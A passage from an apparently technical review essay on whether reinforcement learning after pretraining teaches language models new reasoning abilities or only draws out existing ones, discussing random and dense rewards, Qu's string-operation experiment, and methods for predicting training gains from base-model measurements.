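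A failure is better evidence that the base lacks an ability if several well-tuned recipes of different kinds fail, the base never succeeds in many tries, and it also fails at the component steps. In *PRISM* (2026), reinforcement learning left most bases near zero on AIME unless they had first been through mid-training. Some of those bases may have lacked the ability, but the failure alone couldn't show whether mid-training had supplied missing knowledge or only made existing knowledge easier to use.

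### An uninformative reward worked, so the ability was there

If random rewards raise a model's average score over many seeds, the model must already have had whatever produces the right answers, though this may not be the ability the test is meant to measure. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many MATH-500 questions from their opening words, so some of its gain may have come from memorised answers. It is safer to conclude that the base model had the ability when the questions are new and its starting score is reliable.

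Conversely, a model that doesn't improve when trained with random rewards may still have the ability. Clay and colleagues trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%. The model clearly had the ability before this training damaged it. OLMo 2's checkpoints likewise responded to correct rewards long before they responded to random ones.

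The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it trained on 100 mathematics prompts. When it trained on 10,000 varied chat prompts, its MATH score barely improved and its score on AMC, another competition test, fell. Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards help only if the prompts are narrow and the model already strongly favours correct answers. The Olmo result fits this poorly, since a model that is right 86% of the time should have benefited. The two prompt sets also differed in size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of narrowness.

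### Bases differ more than recipes, so pretraining is the source

The three starting models in the AIME experiment have identical pretraining and differ only because of a round of fine-tuning. The average over the two rewards ranges from 0 to 86.3 depending on the starting model, while the average over the three models differs by only 27.6 points between the rewards. If these were public models with undisclosed histories, we might wrongly attribute most of the variation to pretraining.

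Comparisons of public models can mislead in the same way. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 post-training runs (16 used reinforcement learning and two used distillation) from two starting models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Runs from the same starting model largely agreed on which hard problems improved, but the average gains on each problem correlated at only 0.25 between the two starting models. Duan attributes the pattern of gains to the base model, but the two starting models share their pretraining, because DeepSeek made the second by distilling R1 into the first. The difference must come from the distillation or from later conditions, such as the token limit in the tests, which was about ten times higher for the distilled model.

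The inference holds when the bases differ only in their pretraining, as in Tice and colleagues' experiments, and the recipes cover a realistic range. Choosing different bases or recipes can reverse which of the two seems to matter more, as it can with shares of variance.

### Recipes give similar results, so post-training matters little

On the model fine-tuned towards the answer, the sparse reward gave 85.9% and the dense reward gave 86.7%. Both raised the score by about 60 points, so post-training still mattered a great deal, but the choice of reward made little difference. On the unmodified model, the same choice made a difference of 82 points.

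Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found a similar contrast between two models when they varied the amount of SFT before identical reinforcement learning. More SFT data raised the final score of Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct but barely changed that of the Qwen3-4B base. Someone who tested only Qwen would have concluded that the SFT data hardly matters.

To support the inference, the recipes need to be strong, differ greatly from one another, and give similar results on several bases. The grid should also include the untrained models, and scores should be well below the ceiling.

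### Predicting gains before training

All four inferences explain results researchers have already seen. A stronger test is to measure something in each base, use it to predict each recipe's gain, and only then train. The researchers should check the predictions on bases they didn't use to form the prediction rule, and compare the errors with those of a simple guess, such as no gain.

A model that starts strong usually finishes strong, so it is important to predict gains as well as final scores. Duan tested several measurements, including the starting model's success rate, the probability it gave to correct solutions, and a larger model's success rate. At best, these accounted for 54% and 58% of the explainable variance (the part on which independent runs agree) in final accuracy on the two starting models, but only 30% and 24% for gains. The gains from another group's run on the same model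 predicted a new run's gains better than any of these measurements. So the starting model has properties that determine which problems improve, but the usual measurements don't capture most of them.

### What Primitives and Paths predicts

Qu proposes two measurements. *Full-solution support* is how often the base produces a complete correct solution. Qu estimates it with pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 tries. *Primitive coverage* is how reliably the base performs each component skill when the prompt says which one to use. A problem's coverage is the base's success rate on the weakest of the skills the problem requires. Together, the measurements indicate whether reinforcement learning will amplify what the base already does, will have to teach it to combine its skills, or should come after other training. High support with low coverage suggests that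 the measurements are faulty or that the base is using a shortcut, such as memorised answers.

The test task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 52718 gives 27185 and then 57185. Each problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G.

Qu fine-tuned each of three small models on F alone or on both operations, then on 0, 100 or 300 examples of combining the two operations, which gave six checkpoints per model. Qu then trained all 18 checkpoints for 150 GRPO updates, with three seeds each. Each cell gives pass@64 before GRPO, then the success rate on a single try afterwards, both as percentages.

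| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 3.3 → 17.2 | 2.0 → 23.4 | 9.3 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0 → 45.2 | 63.3 → 97.9 | 7.3 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3 → 98.8 | 98.7 → 98.9 | 53.3 → 86.8 |

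Qu doesn't give an overall accuracy. By our count, the rule that a checkpoint improves only if its pass@64 is above zero is right for 17 of the 18 checkpoints. The exception is Gemma after training on F and G. It had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, so it earned some rewards, and measuring support on the training problems would have shown this. A rule based only on coverage, that checkpoints trained on both operations improve and the others don't, is right for 13.

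For the nine checkpoints that started above zero, ranking by pass@64 also matches the order of the final scores, apart from one swapped pair. Ranking by single-try success rate is almost as accurate, with two swapped pairs. The gains, however, are largest in the middle of the range, because the strongest checkpoints had little room to improve.

The result of 17 out of 18 is less impressive than it sounds. GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that all earn zero, so the failures largely confirm how the algorithm works. Qu gives no principled way to choose the cut-offs between high and low in advance, and the 18 checkpoints come from only three models on one artificial task.

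Qu also acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that coverage improves the prediction once support is known. Coverage does seem to affect how easily a model gains support. After 100 combined examples, all three models that knew both operations could solve some problems, while none of those that knew only F could. But testing a skill on its own can miss it. After 300 combined examples, the models that had started with only F used G correctly in some solutions while scoring 0% or 1% on G alone.

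### Predictions for ordinary language models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, came closer to the full test, using seven of the bases that Zeng and colleagues had trained with correct rewards. By their rule, a trained model with N tries succeeds about as often as its base does with αN^β tries and a suitable method of sampling or search. β is 0.6 for MATH-500 and 1 for science questions and instruction following. They estimated how α differs for each model using only measurements of its base and a formula fitted to the other models.

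The rule's predictions were off by an average of 4.2 points. Predicting no gain, by using the base's own score with the same number of tries, would have been off by about 7.8. On three trained models added later, the rule's errors were between 3.3 and 4.9 points. However, five of the original seven models are Qwen models, so when one model was left out, the rule was usually still fitted to close relatives of it.

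Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, measured how often each of 16 bases assigned a higher probability to a good response than to a similar one with deliberate faults. This rate correlated at about 0.9 with the scores of the developers' own assistants. They then gave three Qwen bases the same reinforcement learning on medical questions, and the final scores fell in the predicted order, with a 4-billion-parameter base ahead of an older 7-billion-parameter one. However, three models would fall in the right order by chance one time in six. The method also predicts final scores rather than gains from training.

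Predicting how different recipes will work on a single model is easier. Kang and colleagues compared SFT datasets by the model's score after further reinforcement learning. On their Llama and Mistral models, pass@64 after SFT had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with that score, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for ordinary accuracy. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts fine-tuning results from features of the data and the first 100 training steps. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its predictions were within 3 points for 95.1% of held-out runs, compared with 32.8% for predictions from perplexity. But a new model needs its own set of training runs. With 400 runs on Llama 3 8B Instruct, 73.3% of predictions were within 3 points.

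### Does reinforcement learning only elicit?

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for the elicitation view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with RLVR beat their bases when each had only a few tries per problem, but the bases caught up when given many tries. A base that solves a problem in 1% of its tries has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If training raises that rate to 50%, the model looks as if it has learned something new, although the base could already find the solution.

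Sun and colleagues support this view for one recipe by predicting much of its gain from extra sampling and search on the base. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) adds theoretical support, proving that if the reward depends only on the outcome, improving much on the base can require exponentially many reward checks in the worst case.

Clay and colleagues argue that this limit comes from sparse rewards and not from reinforcement learning itself. In a second experiment, models had to produce a film quotation exactly. The sparse reward required the whole quotation, with a penalty for extra text, while the dense one measured how close the output was:

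r = max(0, 1 − D/n)

Here D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the quotation, and n is the length of the longer text. If n is 60 and D is 15, the reward is 0.75. Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation in 0.5% of its tries before training, 10.0% after training with the sparse reward and 48.8% after training with the dense reward. The dense reward was higher for incorrect attempts that were closer to the quotation, so the model could improve before it ever got the quotation right.

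So reinforcement learning may still teach a model something it failed to learn from right-or-wrong rewards. But the experiments don't show that dense rewards can create an ability the model lacked. Every model that started at 0% stayed there, even with dense rewards. The unmodified model in the AIME experiment started at 3.9%, which gives it about a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 tries, so by Yue and colleagues' standard it already had the ability. The dense reward also included a list of the solution's steps, so part of what the model learned came from the researchers who wrote the list.

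The model fine-tuned to avoid the answer 117 is a partial exception. It never gave the right answer, but its average dense reward rose to about 0.6, the reward for completing all five steps without the right answer, or for answering 118. It apparently learned to do most of the reasoning, though it may already have known the algebra, since the fine-tuning had only discouraged the correct answer.

Right-or-wrong rewards can also increase how many problems a model solves when given many tries. In Qu's experiment, they raised pass@64 from 9.3% to 55.1% for the Qwen2.5 checkpoint that had been trained on F and then on 300 combinations. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas after SFT it mainly made existing solutions more frequent. Elicitation therefore describes many RLVR results well, but not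 all.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, saw both effects in small models they had pretrained on chess games. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Even a move with a 5% probability has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 tries, so whether such a move counts as new depends on how many tries the base model gets.

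### How the strength of the recipe limits the conclusion

A grid of short training runs can't show what longer training would do. Clay and colleagues' Qwen2-7B model made almost no progress on the film quotation for about 40 steps, and then reached 99.9% with the sparse reward. If they had stopped at step 40, they would have recorded a failure. The unmodified model in the AIME experiment started from a similar success rate, so a longer run with the sparse reward might have worked there too.

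Singhal and colleagues ran 20 steps of reinforcement learning on their software agents, with one seed. The model with extra mid-training kept its lead of about 2 points, but they say 20 steps are too few to measure a gain from reinforcement learning. Results from even a few hundred steps may be hard to extrapolate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and continued both to step 350. The run on mathematics kept improving at about the same rate for each proportional increase in computing, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off.

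More training can also change which base looks better. Shen and colleagues describe the score R after an amount of reinforcement learning compute C, before it nears its ceiling, as:

R = R₀ + B(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R₀ is the score at a reference amount of training, C₀, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in training. Suppose base X scores 40 at C₀ and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while base Y scores 35 and gains 10. X leads in a short experiment that stops at C₀, the two are level after ten times as much training, and Y leads by 5 points after a hundred times as much.

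In the chess experiments, models with more pretraining generally improved faster. As the amount of reinforcement learning increased, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score after reinforcement learning strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99, so a short recipe would have understated the effect of pretraining. In distillation, by contrast, the gap between Llama and Qwen was much smaller with more data. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that models given prolonged reinforcement learning solved tasks on which the base had failed even with many tries. Sun and colleagues limit their claims to the training lengths they tested.

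Researchers can reduce this problem by saving several checkpoints from every run and plotting the gain against the amount of training. If the curves for two bases are still rising or converging at the end, the grid's results apply only to recipes of that length.
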